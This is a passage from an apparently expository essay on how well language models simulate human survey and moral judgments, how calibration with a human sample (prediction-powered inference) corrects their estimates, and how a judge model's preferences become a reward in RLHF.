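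Correlations can also mislead, depending on whether researchers calculate them across questions or across people. Suppose Ann rates four acts at −4, −1, 2 and 3, and Ben rates them at −2, −1, 0 and 3. A model rates the acts at −3, −1, 1 and 3 for both of their twins. Across the four acts, the twins' ratings correlate at 0.98 with Ann's and 0.96 with Ben's, because Ann, Ben and the twins all rank the acts in the same order. But the twins' ratings don't show that Ann is harsher than Ben on the first act, because both twins rate it at −3.

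Joon Sung Park's team calculated correlations across questions for each person, as we just did for Ann and Ben. Peng and colleagues calculated them across people for each question, which is a much harder test and the relevant one for learning who disagrees with whom. The easier test may be good enough for a developer who only wants the typical verdict on each act, but that developer doesn't need digital twins.

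*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that human answers are noisy and depend on context, which limits how well any twin can do. This explains some of the shortfall, but the limit is probably well above a correlation of 0.20. If people's answers on two occasions correlated at only 0.5, a twin that knew each person's stable opinion perfectly would still correlate with their answers at √0.5, or about 0.71. Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation they got was 0.23.

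The twins did better than average on questions about conflict and helping others, which is encouraging for simulating moral judgments. They did worse on questions about politics and on questions that have a more socially acceptable answer, as many moral questions do.

### Whose answers the default resembles

When a persona has little effect, a simulated participant mostly gives the model's default answer, so it matters whose views that answer is close to. In Peng and colleagues' study, the simulated twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, the twins' answers differed by 17.5% of the scale from those of a model with no persona, but by 25.2% from those of the real people they simulated.

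Peng and colleagues found that the twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. This may reflect whose writing is in the training data. But some of the difference could arise simply because a model that tends to answer near the middle of the scale will be closer to people who do too. In the Pew study, the average error was larger for Black adults (15.1 points) than for white adults (12.5).

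The default is also skewed toward particular opinions. Compared with the answers of the people they represented, the twins' answers showed more trust in others, more willingness to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare, more acceptance of hiring by algorithm, and less concern that targeted advertising is intrusive. A developer who used the twins as judges would introduce a fairly specific outlook, favorable to both public services and technology companies.

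Political labels don't capture real disagreement very well, and a model's default answers may differ from those of other models. Park and colleagues had text-davinci-003 rate how much considerations such as harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity matter to right and wrong. Even in runs where the model's self-reported politics were strongly liberal, its ratings were closer to those of human conservatives than human liberals. One possible reason is that conservatives tend to rate all five as important, so a model that rates everything as important will look conservative.

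There is less evidence from outside the United States. In the European Social Survey simulations, the answers did not predict national differences until the prompt named the country. GPT-4.1 predicted views on family life better for Hungary than for Greece, which doesn't fit a simple divide between the West and everyone else. Naming a country can only help if the model has learned something about its people. Wang and colleagues note that 37% of the world's population has never used the internet, and those people have written very little of the text that models learn from.

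## Whether agreement holds on questions the model has not seen

Models can often predict the results of experiments that were still unpublished when their training ended, but they can also miss a one-letter change that turns a cruel act into a harmless one. Both findings matter more for AI feedback than agreement on famous examples, because a judge model almost always compares newly written replies.

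Most tests of simulated participants use published materials, and the models were probably trained on many of these along with the human results. A model that gives the human answer may have learned something general about how people judge, or only that answer. Even *Position* (2025), a defence of simulation as a research method, lists generalization (doing well on cases that differ from the training data) among five challenges for the field.

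### Ruling out recall

The simplest way to check whether a model has seen a study is to ask it. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024), which covers 133 published findings, used this check on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the answers indicated no knowledge of the papers. This is poor evidence, because a model has no list of its training texts, and a text can change the model's probabilities even if the model cannot name that text.

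According to *How are those AI participants doing anyway*, an online review of early simulation studies, Dillion and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the opening words of test items and looked at how it completed them. A model that supplies the rest of a scenario word for word has memorised it, but one that can't may still have learned the verdict from an article that described the same act in other words.

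A stronger test uses studies that nobody had published or posted by the model's training cutoff, so their results can't have been in its training data. The test goes out of date, though, because each new model has a later cutoff and its training data may include those studies. A new study may also test an old idea. For example, a 2023 experiment on whether people trust a message more when it comes from their own party repeats a great deal of older research.

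Researchers can also change the wording of an old item. They can change its surface details but keep its meaning, as Horton and colleagues did when they replaced the snow shovels with bread. A model that relied on the exact words would then fail, but one that recognised the underlying story would not. To detect that second kind of model, researchers can change the meaning and keep the surface details, because the model will give the old answer, which is now wrong.

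### Experiments from after the cutoff

The strongest favourable evidence appeared in *Nature* in July 2026. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, covering 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The original researchers had preregistered every experiment, committing to a plan before seeing the data, so the results are less likely to be flukes picked out afterwards.

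In an experiment of this kind, researchers might show half the participants a message about climate policy and then ask everyone how much they support the policy. The treatment effect is the average answer of those who saw the message minus the average answer of those who didn't. Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 answer as Americans with various demographic profiles in each condition, then calculated the simulated effect the same way.

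GPT-4's predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, about as strongly as pooled human forecasts did. The correlation remained high for studies that had not been published or posted by GPT-4's cutoff, and open-weight models also did well. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues on a slightly different set of effects, reported a correlation of 0.85 overall and 0.90 for unpublished studies. Because the correlation was no lower for unpublished studies, recall of published results can't explain it.

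This success is compatible with the 12-point errors that Pew Research Center found, because a treatment effect is a difference between two conditions. If simulated support for a policy is 12 points too low both with and without the message, the subtraction removes the error. A judge model that compares two replies may benefit from the same cancellation, but less so when the replies differ in many ways, because its errors on the two are then less likely to be equal.

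In a commentary on the study, the economist Steve Bickley notes that GPT-4 predicted effects around twice as large as the real ones. This doesn't matter to a researcher who only wants the most persuasive of several messages, but it misleads one who has to decide how many participants to recruit. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so someone who plans for twice the true effect will recruit a quarter of the people required. Human forecasters also overestimate effects, according to taz's *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*, a German news report on the study. Bickley reports that averaged human and GPT-4 forecasts were more accurate than either alone.

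Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, very large studies that typically compare many interventions aimed at the same outcome. Across 606 effects, the correlations were lower but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. One likely reason they were lower is that interventions with a shared aim have similar effects, so telling strong treatments from weak ones raises the correlation less. Replies to the same question are similar in the same way, so the megastudies are the better guide to a judge model's task.

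Bickley also reports that accuracy varied somewhat by group and was higher for white and Republican samples. Pew found the same pattern for race but the opposite for party: its simulated Democrats were closer to real Democrats than its simulated Republicans were to real Republicans. The results on party may differ because Pew measured levels of opinion rather than changes in it.

Results from other forecasting studies are mixed. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, had models forecast the effects in one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, those of 119 human experts at 0.87, and GPT-3.5's at only 0.07. The GPT-3.5 model family had reached 0.95 on moral ratings, which suggests that a model can agree closely with people on published items without being able to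 predict what changes their answers. Lehr et al. (2024) also found that ChatGPT could simulate known results but had little success with highly novel data.

In August 2026, TechRadar's *Researchers found GPT-4 could anticipate human responses* covered a study in which GPT-4 estimated people's average answers to personality questions before anyone had answered them. The estimates correlated with the real averages at 0.71 and 0.85. The questions were new, but GPT-4 had written them itself, and a model probably predicts people's reactions more accurately when the phrasing is its own.

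For economic games, Marginal Revolution's *Pathbreaking paper on AI simulations of human behavior* (2025) quotes a summary of a preregistered test. The researchers built agents from human data on a few "seed" games and had them predict play in a random sample of 1,500 other games. On average, the agents predicted play better than game theory's equilibria and better than agents built without the seed data, though both of those match people poorly. In a small set of new games, the agents also predicted play better than the most relevant published human data did. Agreement therefore held on unseen games in this test, for agents built from human data on related games.

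### Effects that people don't show

A model that predicts an effect whenever a researcher looks for one will reproduce most published findings, because journals mostly publish effects. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, provide the evidence needed to check for this. They randomly selected 50 articles published between 2015 and 2024 in five psychology and management journals, and reran the articles' 156 scenario experiments on GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. Each experiment used as many model runs as the original had participants. Each run included only one condition, so the model couldn't infer what the researchers were comparing.

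A finding counted as reproduced if the simulated effect was statistically significant and went in the same direction as the human one. A main effect is the difference one factor makes, such as whether a manager lied. An interaction occurs when one factor changes the effect of another, as when a lie harms a friend's reputation more than a stranger's.

| | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
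| Main effects reproduced | 72.7% | 80.6% | 76.2% |
| Interactions reproduced | 45.7% | 61.7% | 62.9% |
| Significant main effects where people showed none | 67.8% | 79.5% | 82.8% |
| Change in the difference between conditions | +147% | +271% | +234% |
| Change in standard deviation | −45% | −52% | −44% |

The third row of the table makes the result in the first less impressive. GPT-4 produced a significant main effect in 80.6% of all cases, and people did in 73.4%. Together with the 67.8%, these figures imply that GPT-4 found an effect in about 85% of the cases where people had shown one and 68% of the cases where they hadn't. Suppose half the effects on a researcher's list would be significant in a human study. If GPT-4 produces a significant result for one of them, the probability that people would too rises only from 50% to 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.68), or 56%.

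The direction of the simulated effect is more informative. GPT-4's main effects had the same direction as people's 79.7% of the time, so a researcher who had predicted a direction would learn more than this calculation implies.

Cui and colleagues offer a more favorable explanation of the extra effects. Models don't get tired or distracted, so they may pick up real effects that noise hid in the human data. This could well be true of some, since human studies with too few participants often miss small effects. But the statistical tests can't confirm it. Runs of a single model are draws from the same probabilities, so a significant difference only means that two prompts produced different probabilities, which differently worded prompts nearly always do. With enough runs, almost any difference becomes significant, whether or not it would matter to people.

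Compression makes this worse. A standard measure of effect size is

> d = difference between the two averages / standard deviation of the answers

so halving the spread of the answers doubles d even if the averages are exactly right. The models' answers had about half the human spread. Their averages were also much further apart, and Cui and colleagues find that this contributed more to the inflated effects than the reduced spread did.

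In preference data, the equivalent of a null result is people having no overall preference between two replies. A judge model that behaved like these models would often favour one reply consistently.

Cui and colleagues looked for signs of recall in three ways. GPT-4 reproduced 75.0% of main effects from before 2022 and 68.2% of later ones. It reproduced 73.5% of those from open-access articles and 65.1% of those from paywalled ones, and almost equal shares from more and less cited papers. None of these gaps was statistically significant, but the first two are in the direction expected from recall, so they don't rule out a modest contribution. The 2022 split is a weak test for the other two models, because both came out in 2024 and their training data could have covered many of the later studies.

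Topic made more difference for GPT-4. It reproduced 41.5% of effects that involved race, compared with 76.8% of the rest, and 57.8% of those that involved gender, compared with 74.3% of the rest. Claude showed no significant gap for either. The detailed results don't support the abstract's claim that rates were also significantly lower for ethics. Claude's rate was 76.6% for studies with ethical content and 82.7% for the others, a gap that could be due to chance, and ethics made no significant difference for GPT-4 after controlling for other features of the studies.

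Cui and colleagues had to adapt the prompts for 35.3% of the studies to emphasise an essential part of the scenario or its context that the models had missed in early trials. This is reasonable when the aim is to repeat a known experiment. But prompts can't be adapted this way for a judge model that reads thousands of new replies, because nobody knows in advance which words it will overlook.

### A beard cut to shame and a beard cut to shave

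In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Sarah Schröder and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether models overlook words. They took 30 of the 464 acts behind the original correlation of 0.95 and changed the meaning of each with a small change in wording. In one case they replaced a single letter, so that a person who cut off a local elder's beard "to shame him" now did it "to shave him".

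They recruited 400 Americans, of whom 374 passed an attention check, and randomly assigned each to rate either the original acts or the reworded ones from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur rated both sets ten times each, after seeing some example ratings, as in the 2023 study. They told both the people and the models that some acts would seem bizarre and that the surprising words weren't errors.

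| Original act | Changed to | People | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him | to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigned to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | rightfully convicted | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Found a briefcase and tried to locate its owner | its key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Closed the elevator before an elderly neighbor got in | an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
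| Set traps to kill stray cats | rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

GPT-4o-mini rated shaving an elder as nearly the worst thing a person can do. It also gave −3.9 to someone who ran on the course during a marathon in order to win, because the runner in the original scenario had taken a shortcut. Only a few changes, such as replacing cats with rats, moved its rating by more than a point.

| | People | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B | Centaur |
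| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation with people, original acts | | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Correlation with people, reworded acts | | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Average change in rating per act | 2.20 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 1.25 |

Part of this fall was inevitable. The original acts are all clearly good or clearly bad, and people gave none of them an average between −1.9 and 2.3. After the rewording, 28 of the 30 averages lay between −2 and 2, and correlations tend to be lower when the things being rated are closer together. The individual ratings that Schröder and colleagues publish make it possible to estimate how much this matters. The standard deviation of people's averages fell from about 2.9 to 1.3. If a model's rating equals the human average plus a random error of typical size e, and the human averages have standard deviation s, then

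> r = s / √(s² + e²)

A correlation of 0.99 with a spread (s) of 2.9 implies an error (e) of about 0.4. With the same error and a spread of 1.3, the correlation would still be 0.95. GPT-4o-mini's correlation was 0.53, so the narrower range explains very little of the drop.

A more serious objection is that the reworded acts are strange. Few users will ask a chatbot about somebody who blocks his wife from leaving earth, and people found some of these acts confusing too. Their average for helping a man in a wheelchair "into a busy intersection" was 1.76, so some people probably read "across" too. But some of the acts involve ordinary topics, such as prisoners and lost briefcases. Preference data also contains many near-identical texts that differ in a decisive word, such as one reply that advises a user to tell her sister and another that advises her not to. If a judge scores both by their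 general resemblance to kind advice, its scores won't show which one people would prefer.

The models' ratings showed no sign of uncertainty on the acts they got wrong. GPT-4o-mini's ten ratings of the act involving the shaved elder had a standard deviation of 0.17, compared with 2.26 for people's ratings.

### What the rewording test can prove

Schröder and colleagues attribute the results to how models learn. Because training works on sequences of tokens, they expect a model to generalize to text with similar wording, but see no reason to expect it to generalize to text with similar meaning. They cite a related finding from tests of whether models can track what another person believes. In a common version, someone sees a closed container with a misleading label, and the right answer is that she believes the label. When researchers made the container transparent, so that she could see what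 was inside, models often still answered that she believed the label.

The evidence on framing and answer order shows that models change their verdicts when someone replaces "Bitcoin" with "BTC" or relabels the options, though neither change should matter. They also keep the same verdict when someone replaces "wrongfully" with "rightfully", even though that change should affect it.

This explanation is too strong for the evidence, however. Llama's and Centaur's ratings moved more than half as much as people's did, which shouldn't have happened if the models responded only to surface similarity. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Schröder and colleagues couldn't show that these two models' original and reworded ratings were more closely correlated than people's were. They did find significantly different patterns between people's ratings and those of Llama (p = 0.007) and Centaur (p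 = 0.003). This shows that the models differ from people, but it doesn't establish the inability claimed in the paper's title.

Other evidence suggests that agreement does hold on new questions. In the 2026 study by Dillion and colleagues, GPT-5 reached a correlation of 0.97, which would have been very unlikely if it had failed on the newly written half of the scenarios. As with most user questions, those scenarios were new but not designed to mislead. Models seem to handle new acts well when the act is what it appears to be, but some seem to fail badly when a familiar-looking sentence describes an unfamiliar act.

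Schröder and colleagues also cite a proof by van Rooij and colleagues that no feasible procedure can learn, from observations alone, to respond as humans do to every possible input. Any trained model must therefore differ from people on some inputs. The proof doesn't establish how common these inputs are, and a model that failed only on very rare ones could still be useful.

### Centaur and newer models

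Centaur was the most interesting model in the test because its makers built it to simulate people. Binz and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 70B and trained it further on about 10 million responses from 160 psychology experiments. They claim that it can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language". That claim covers the 30 reworded acts, but on them Centaur correlated with people slightly less well (0.61) than the original Llama model did (0.64). With so few acts, this difference is not meaningful, but the results show no benefit from the additional training on human data. Gao and colleagues got a similar result with Centaur in the money request game.

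Bowers and colleagues criticised Centaur on broader grounds. They argue that its makers never gave it hard tests, that it can behave in ways no person could because it isn't bound by the limits of human memory and attention, and that nobody knows how to extract a psychological theory from it. The complaint about hard tests matters to both scientists and developers, but the one about theory matters mostly to scientists, because a developer can use correct predictions without a theory.

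Training on human answers may still help a model predict answers to new questions, despite Centaur's failure. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, by Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, reports that such training brought a model's predictions 36% closer to people's answers in studies the model had never seen.

All four models in the rewording test are old or small by the standards of 2026, and Schröder and colleagues did not test a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Such a model would probably detect that the elder got a shave, since restating the act would bring out the difference. That would establish which way the rating should move, but not how far. People rated the shave 0.48 on average, with answers spread over much of the scale, and no one could work out that average from the sentence alone. Schröder and colleagues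 recommend that researchers check a model against human responses for every new application.

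## Correcting simulated answers with a human sample

If researchers need human answers for every new application anyway, they can use those answers to correct a model as well as to test it. Statistical calibration combines a small human sample with many simulated answers. Under stated assumptions, it estimates people's average answer without inheriting the model's bias. On real human data, it has so far only slightly reduced the number of human answers needed, and it doesn't correct the individual labels in a preference dataset.

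### Why one match isn't enough

The usual alternative is to show that a model matched people in one study and then use it alone in the next. Hullman and colleagues argue that this is safe only under two conditions, which they take from Ludwig and colleagues (2025).

The first condition is that the model's training data contained none of the scenarios that the researcher might have studied. Otherwise, recall could make the model's answers match people's more closely than they would on new scenarios. Researchers rarely check for this. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies in which only one, by Hewitt and colleagues, compared a model's predictions with people's answers on new scenarios. Developers of the largest commercial models don't publish their training data, so researchers using those models can be sure of meeting this condition only with material from after the training cutoff.

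The second condition is that the model's errors are unrelated to what the researcher is studying. Suppose supporters of two equally large parties both donate $5 on average, and a model overstates one party's donations by 50 cents and understates the other's by 50 cents. The model gets the overall average right, but a researcher who uses it to compare the parties will find a $1 gap that doesn't exist. The Pew twins made errors of this kind when they exaggerated the differences between Republicans and Democrats.

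Even highly accurate labels can bias an estimate. Hullman and colleagues describe a simulation by Egami and colleagues (2024) in which a model's labels were right 90% of the time. A regression that used those labels gave an estimate biased by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. To confirm that the errors in a new study are harmless, a researcher would need the human answers, which would make the simulation unnecessary.

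This argument shows only that a past match doesn't guarantee a future one, not that the next simulation is likely to be wrong. GPT-4 predicted the results of unpublished experiments well, so a researcher choosing which of ten messages to test first can reasonably rely on that record. But a researcher who wants to publish a finding about people, or a developer who wants to claim that a judge model reflects public opinion, needs more evidence than a good record on other questions.

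Random sampling partly solves this problem. Manning and Horton define a complete set of games by varying the rules, then draw test games from it at random. A model's accuracy on the test games is a fair estimate of its accuracy on the whole set, even if it memorised some of the games. Calibration also relies on random sampling, but it uses the human sample to remove the model's bias from the estimate.

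### The estimator

Suppose a developer has 10,000 short accounts of things people have done and wants to know what share of them the public would call wrong. A model judges all 10,000. The developer then picks 200 of them at random and asks a different person, also chosen at random, to judge each one. Let M be the model's average over all the cases, and let m and H be the model's and the people's averages over the 200 shared cases. The corrected estimate is

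> M + (H − m)

The model's answer is "wrong" in 80% of all cases and in 78% of the cases that people also judged. People answer "wrong" in 66% of those cases, so the corrected estimate is 80 + (66 − 78) = 68%.

The same sum can be written as 66 + (80 − 78). The model rated the 200 cases as slightly milder than the rest, so the human figure rises by two points. The model's harshness doesn't affect the result because it raises M and m equally.

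Machine learning researchers call this formula prediction-powered inference (PPI). Survey statisticians have had it since the 1970s, as Mozer (2026) points out in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*.

The precision of the estimate depends on how often the model and people disagree about the same case. With N cases in all and n shared ones,

> variance ≈ (variance of the model's answers) / N + (variance of the gaps) / n

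where a gap is the human answer minus the model's answer on one shared case, with "wrong" scored as 1 and "not wrong" as 0. The first part is 0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000 = 0.000016. For the second part, suppose the model and people disagree on 16% of the shared cases. Since the model is harsher by 12 points overall, it must be harsher than the person in 14% of cases and more lenient in 2%. The variance of the gaps is 0.16 − 0.12² = 0.1456, and dividing by 200 gives 0.000728.

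The standard error is the square root of the total, or about 2.7 points. The 200 human answers alone have a variance of 0.66 × 0.34 / 200 = 0.00112 and a standard error of 3.35 points. A developer using only human answers would need about 300 to reach 2.7 points, so the 10,000 simulated answers add as much precision as about 100 more people would. Generating another million would hardly help, because the first part of the variance is only 2% of the total.

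### When the model disagrees more often

If disagreement is high enough, adding the simulated answers makes the estimate worse than the human answers alone. PPI++, a later version of the method, avoids this by giving the simulated answers a weight w:

> H + w(M − m)

A weight of 1 gives the original estimate, and a weight of 0 leaves out the model's answers. The best weight is close to the slope from a regression of the human answers on the model's answers for the shared cases. The table shows how the example changes when only the rate of disagreement varies.

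| Disagreement | Standard error at w = 1 | Worth in human answers at w = 1 | Best w | Worth at best w |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16% | 2.7 points | 302 | 0.7 | 333 |
| 24% | 3.4 points | 196 | 0.5 | 245 |
| 30% | 3.8 points | 155 | 0.3 | 217 |
| 41% | 4.5 points | 113 | 0 | 200 |

At full weight, the model stops helping when disagreement reaches about 24%. The last row shows what we would expect from a model whose answers were unrelated to people's. Giving such a model full weight would make the estimate about as imprecise as if almost half of the human sample were discarded. The best weight for it is zero, which leaves the developer with the 200 human answers.

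The developer has to estimate the weight from the same small sample, so a slight loss is still possible. In *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, a guide to their free software, Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) recommend splitting the human sample in two, choosing the weight on one half and applying it to the other. This keeps the same chance patterns from influencing both steps.

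### What has to be true

The most important assumption is that the shared cases are a random draw from the cases the developer cares about. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 accounts describe everyday acts and 2,000 describe hard dilemmas. The model is 15 points too harsh on the everyday acts and right on average about the dilemmas, so it is 12 points too harsh overall. If the developer shows people only everyday acts because they are quicker to judge, the correction will be 15 points instead of 12, and the estimate will be 65% instead of 68%, a bias that the standard error does not measure.

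Some cases can have a higher chance of being drawn than others, as long as the developer knows the chances. For example, a developer might draw 100 everyday acts and 100 dilemmas. The plain average gap would be 7.5 points, which is too small. Weighting each group by its real share gives 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 0 = 12 points again. Egami and colleagues' version of the method, design-based supervised learning, relies on these known chances.

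The human sample must also represent the target population, which samples of students and online volunteers often don't. Hullman and colleagues point to a method by Guerdan and colleagues for unrepresentative samples. It combines a model of who ended up in the sample with a model of how people answer, and remains valid as long as at least one of the two is correct.

The model must also produce its answers without using the human answers from the shared cases. If a developer rewrites the prompt until the model's answers agree with those of the 200 people, the gap will shrink more on the shared cases than on the other 9,800, and the correction will be too small. This requirement is less strict than the one for using a model alone, because calibration still works if the model's training data covered similar cases.

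Finally, the human sample has to be large enough to estimate the gap reliably. Calibration gives the right answer on average over many samples, but the estimate from any single sample can be wrong. One example in van Loon and Kanopka's guide uses invented data with a true effect of 0.30. The human answers alone gave an estimate of 0.50, and one calibrated method gave 0.18.

A correction applies only to the cases, population, model and prompt it was made for, so a developer who changes any of these needs new human answers.

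### How much it has saved

Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) call a study that combines human and simulated answers in this way a mixed-subjects design. According to Hullman and colleagues, Broska's team added 100,000 simulated decisions in moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones to estimate which features of a dilemma influence people's choices. The combined data were at best as informative as 11,275 human decisions, a gain of 13%, or one extra human decision for every 78 simulated ones. Broska is one of Hullman's co-authors, so this modest assessment comes partly from someone with a stake in the method. Krsteski and colleagues (2025) applied PPI to two large social surveys, with 100 human answers as the reference, and gained up to 14%.

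These gains are about what the mathematics would lead us to expect. With a very large number of simulated answers and the best weight, n human answers become worth

> n / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between human and simulated answers across the shared cases. A correlation of 0.3 adds only 10%, 0.5 adds 33% and 0.7 nearly doubles the sample. The best correlation between people and their digital twins on new studies was 0.23, which would add 6%. The very high correlations for moral ratings don't apply here, because they compare a model with the average of many people's ratings, and single answers are much noisier.

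Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, extend calibration to experiments, which measure how much a change in the scenario alters people's answers. They derive estimators that are unbiased even in small samples if the design meets certain conditions. For one estimator, the model answers two versions of every case, for example one where the harm is a means and one where it is a side effect. The researcher then uses the difference between the two answers, which cancels the errors they share, as it did in GPT-4's forecasts of treatment effects.

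Their software also plans how to divide a budget between human and simulated answers. In the guide's example, the budget is $5,000, a human answer costs $5 and a simulated one costs a cent. The best plan is to recruit 970 people and simulate 7,500 further cases in both versions, which spends 97% of the money on people. This should give the same precision as about 1,900 people, nearly twice the 1,000 that the budget would buy without a model. But the example uses invented data, in which the simulated answers have correlations of roughly 0.64 and 0.77 with the human ones, so a real study would probably gain much less.

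At those prices, the 10,000 simulated answers in the worked example would cost $100. They replace about $500 worth of human answers with 16% disagreement and full weight, but only about $85 worth with 30% disagreement and the best weight. In the second case, the developer would do better to recruit 20 more people instead.

In *Validating language models as study participants*, a blog post about her group's paper, Jessica Hullman attributes the small gains partly to noise in human behaviour. She expects larger gains for text labelling, where people usually agree more. Some preference data, such as comparisons where one reply is plainly abusive, is probably closer to text labelling. Comparisons that depend on a contested moral question are more like survey answers, so a developer should expect less from calibration on them.

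### Training the model on human answers

Researchers can also use human answers to change the model itself. Kolluri and colleagues did this with SocSci210, a dataset they built from 210 social science experiments on representative American samples. It contains 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants. Each training example gives a participant's demographic details, the text they read and a question, and the model learns to produce that participant's answer. Centaur had earlier been trained in a similar way on psychology experiments.

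Kolluri and colleagues trained two small open models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40. They measured the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and human answers, with every scale converted to run from 0 to 1. For Qwen2.5 14B, training reduced the distance by 26%, from 0.205 to 0.151, while GPT-4o scored 0.174 without extra training. Before training, Qwen did no better on this measure than answers spread evenly over the whole scale, which would have scored 0.203.

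The benefit was larger when the human data were closer to the question. For Llama 3 8B, the best method reduced the distance by 30% on new experiments, by 49% when the model had trained on other questions from the same experiments, and by 71% when it had trained on the same questions under other conditions.

Qwen's accuracy at predicting individuals fell slightly, from 72.9% to 69.5%. This is the same trade-off as in the example with the two parties. A different training method taught the model to prefer the person's own answer to that of someone with another profile. This raised accuracy to 74.0% but improved the distribution less.

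Fine-tuning improves predictions because the model learns how people tend to answer many kinds of questions. It can't give the same guarantee as calibration because the human answers come from other studies. Fine-tuning doesn't measure the size or direction of the remaining error in a new experiment, and a researcher can't infer either from an average improvement over 40 others. SocSci210 also covers only Americans and closed questions. Kolluri and colleagues warn that better accuracy may make users overconfident.

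The two methods work well together. If fine-tuning reduced disagreement in the worked example from 24% to 16%, the same 200 human answers would be worth 333 instead of 245 at the best weight. The developer would have to keep those answers out of the fine-tuning data, for the same reason that the prompt mustn't depend on them.

### An average and ten thousand labels

Calibration estimates one number, such as the share of acts that people would call wrong, but a developer needs a label for every item to train a reward model. In the worked example, the model labels 8,000 of the 10,000 acts "wrong", while the corrected estimate implies that people would label about 6,800 that way. Calibration doesn't identify which labels account for the difference of about 1,200.

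Changing 1,200 randomly chosen "wrong" labels to "not wrong" would correct the average but make the individual labels less accurate. With 16% disagreement, about 1,600 of the original labels differ from what a person would have said. Only about 18% of the model's "wrong" labels are among them, so roughly 215 of the changes would fix a label and 985 would make a correct label incorrect. The number of mismatched labels would rise to almost 2,400.

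A variant from Ludwig and colleagues does adjust each answer. The researcher uses the shared cases to estimate the model's average error on each kind of case, then subtracts it. If the model labels everyday acts "wrong" 15 percentage points too often, each "wrong" label on an everyday act becomes 0.85 instead of 1. This corrects the averages for everyday acts and for dilemmas. But the adjustment is the same for every everyday act, so it can't change which of two such acts the model rates as worse. A judge model that compares two replies of the same kind would still choose the same one. Adjusting those choices would require much more detailed estimates of the model's errors, and therefore many more human labels.

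Hullman warns in her blog post that labels which closely match people's can still mislead a researcher who uses them in a regression, if the remaining errors are related to a variable in the analysis. A reward model has the same weakness, as with the judge biased towards generous answers. A developer who suspects that a judge favours polite replies can use calibration to estimate how often people choose the more polite of two replies, then compare that with how often the judge does.

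## How a judge model's verdicts become a training reward

Developers turn a judge model's verdicts into a reward whose size depends on how consistently the judge prefers one reply to another. A judge that chooses the same reply as most people can therefore still distort training by choosing it more consistently than people do.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the method, describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person would prefer one reply to another with the probability that a model would. Any difference between the two probabilities ends up in the reward.

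### From two replies to a reward

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a colleague expenses about $40 a month in taxi rides she never took, and asks whether to report her. The developer has the model write two replies. Reply A advises talking to the colleague first and reporting her only if she continues. Reply B advises reporting her to the finance department straight away.

The developer puts the conversation and both replies into a prompt for the judge model. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes a prompt with four parts: instructions, optional worked examples, the text to judge, and an ending such as "Preferred Response=", after which the natural next token is "1" or "2". The software rescales the probabilities of these two tokens to add up to 1. If the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.56 and "2" a probability of 0.14, with the rest spread over other tokens,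 Reply A gets a score of 0.56 / 0.70 = 0.80.

Some of that 0.80 may come from listing Reply A first, so the developer runs the judge again with the order reversed and averages the two results. If Reply A gets 0.50 when it comes second, the final label is 0.65. Lee and colleagues found that their largest judge chose the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, usually the first, and their smallest did so for 56%, nearly always the second. Averaging pulls the labels for these pairs towards 0.5, so position no longer determines which reply wins.

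The developer then fits a reward model, which gives each reply a score, r. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring Reply A depends only on the difference between the two scores:

> P(A preferred) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of one point gives 0.73. If p is the judge's label for Reply A, training adjusts the reward model to make this loss as small as possible:

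> loss = −p ln σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − p) ln σ(r(B) − r(A))

When a single human rater marks Reply A as better, p is 1 and the second term disappears. For any p between 0 and 1, the loss is smallest when σ(r(A) − r(B)) equals p, which means that

> r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

With a label of 0.65, the gap is ln(0.65 / 0.35), or about 0.62. A real reward model won't match this gap exactly, because it fits many thousands of pairs and what it learns from one pair changes its scores for others. That is also why it can score replies that no judge has evaluated.

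Finally, the developer uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring replies more likely. Lee and colleagues maximise

> the average of (1 − β) × r(reply) − β × KL

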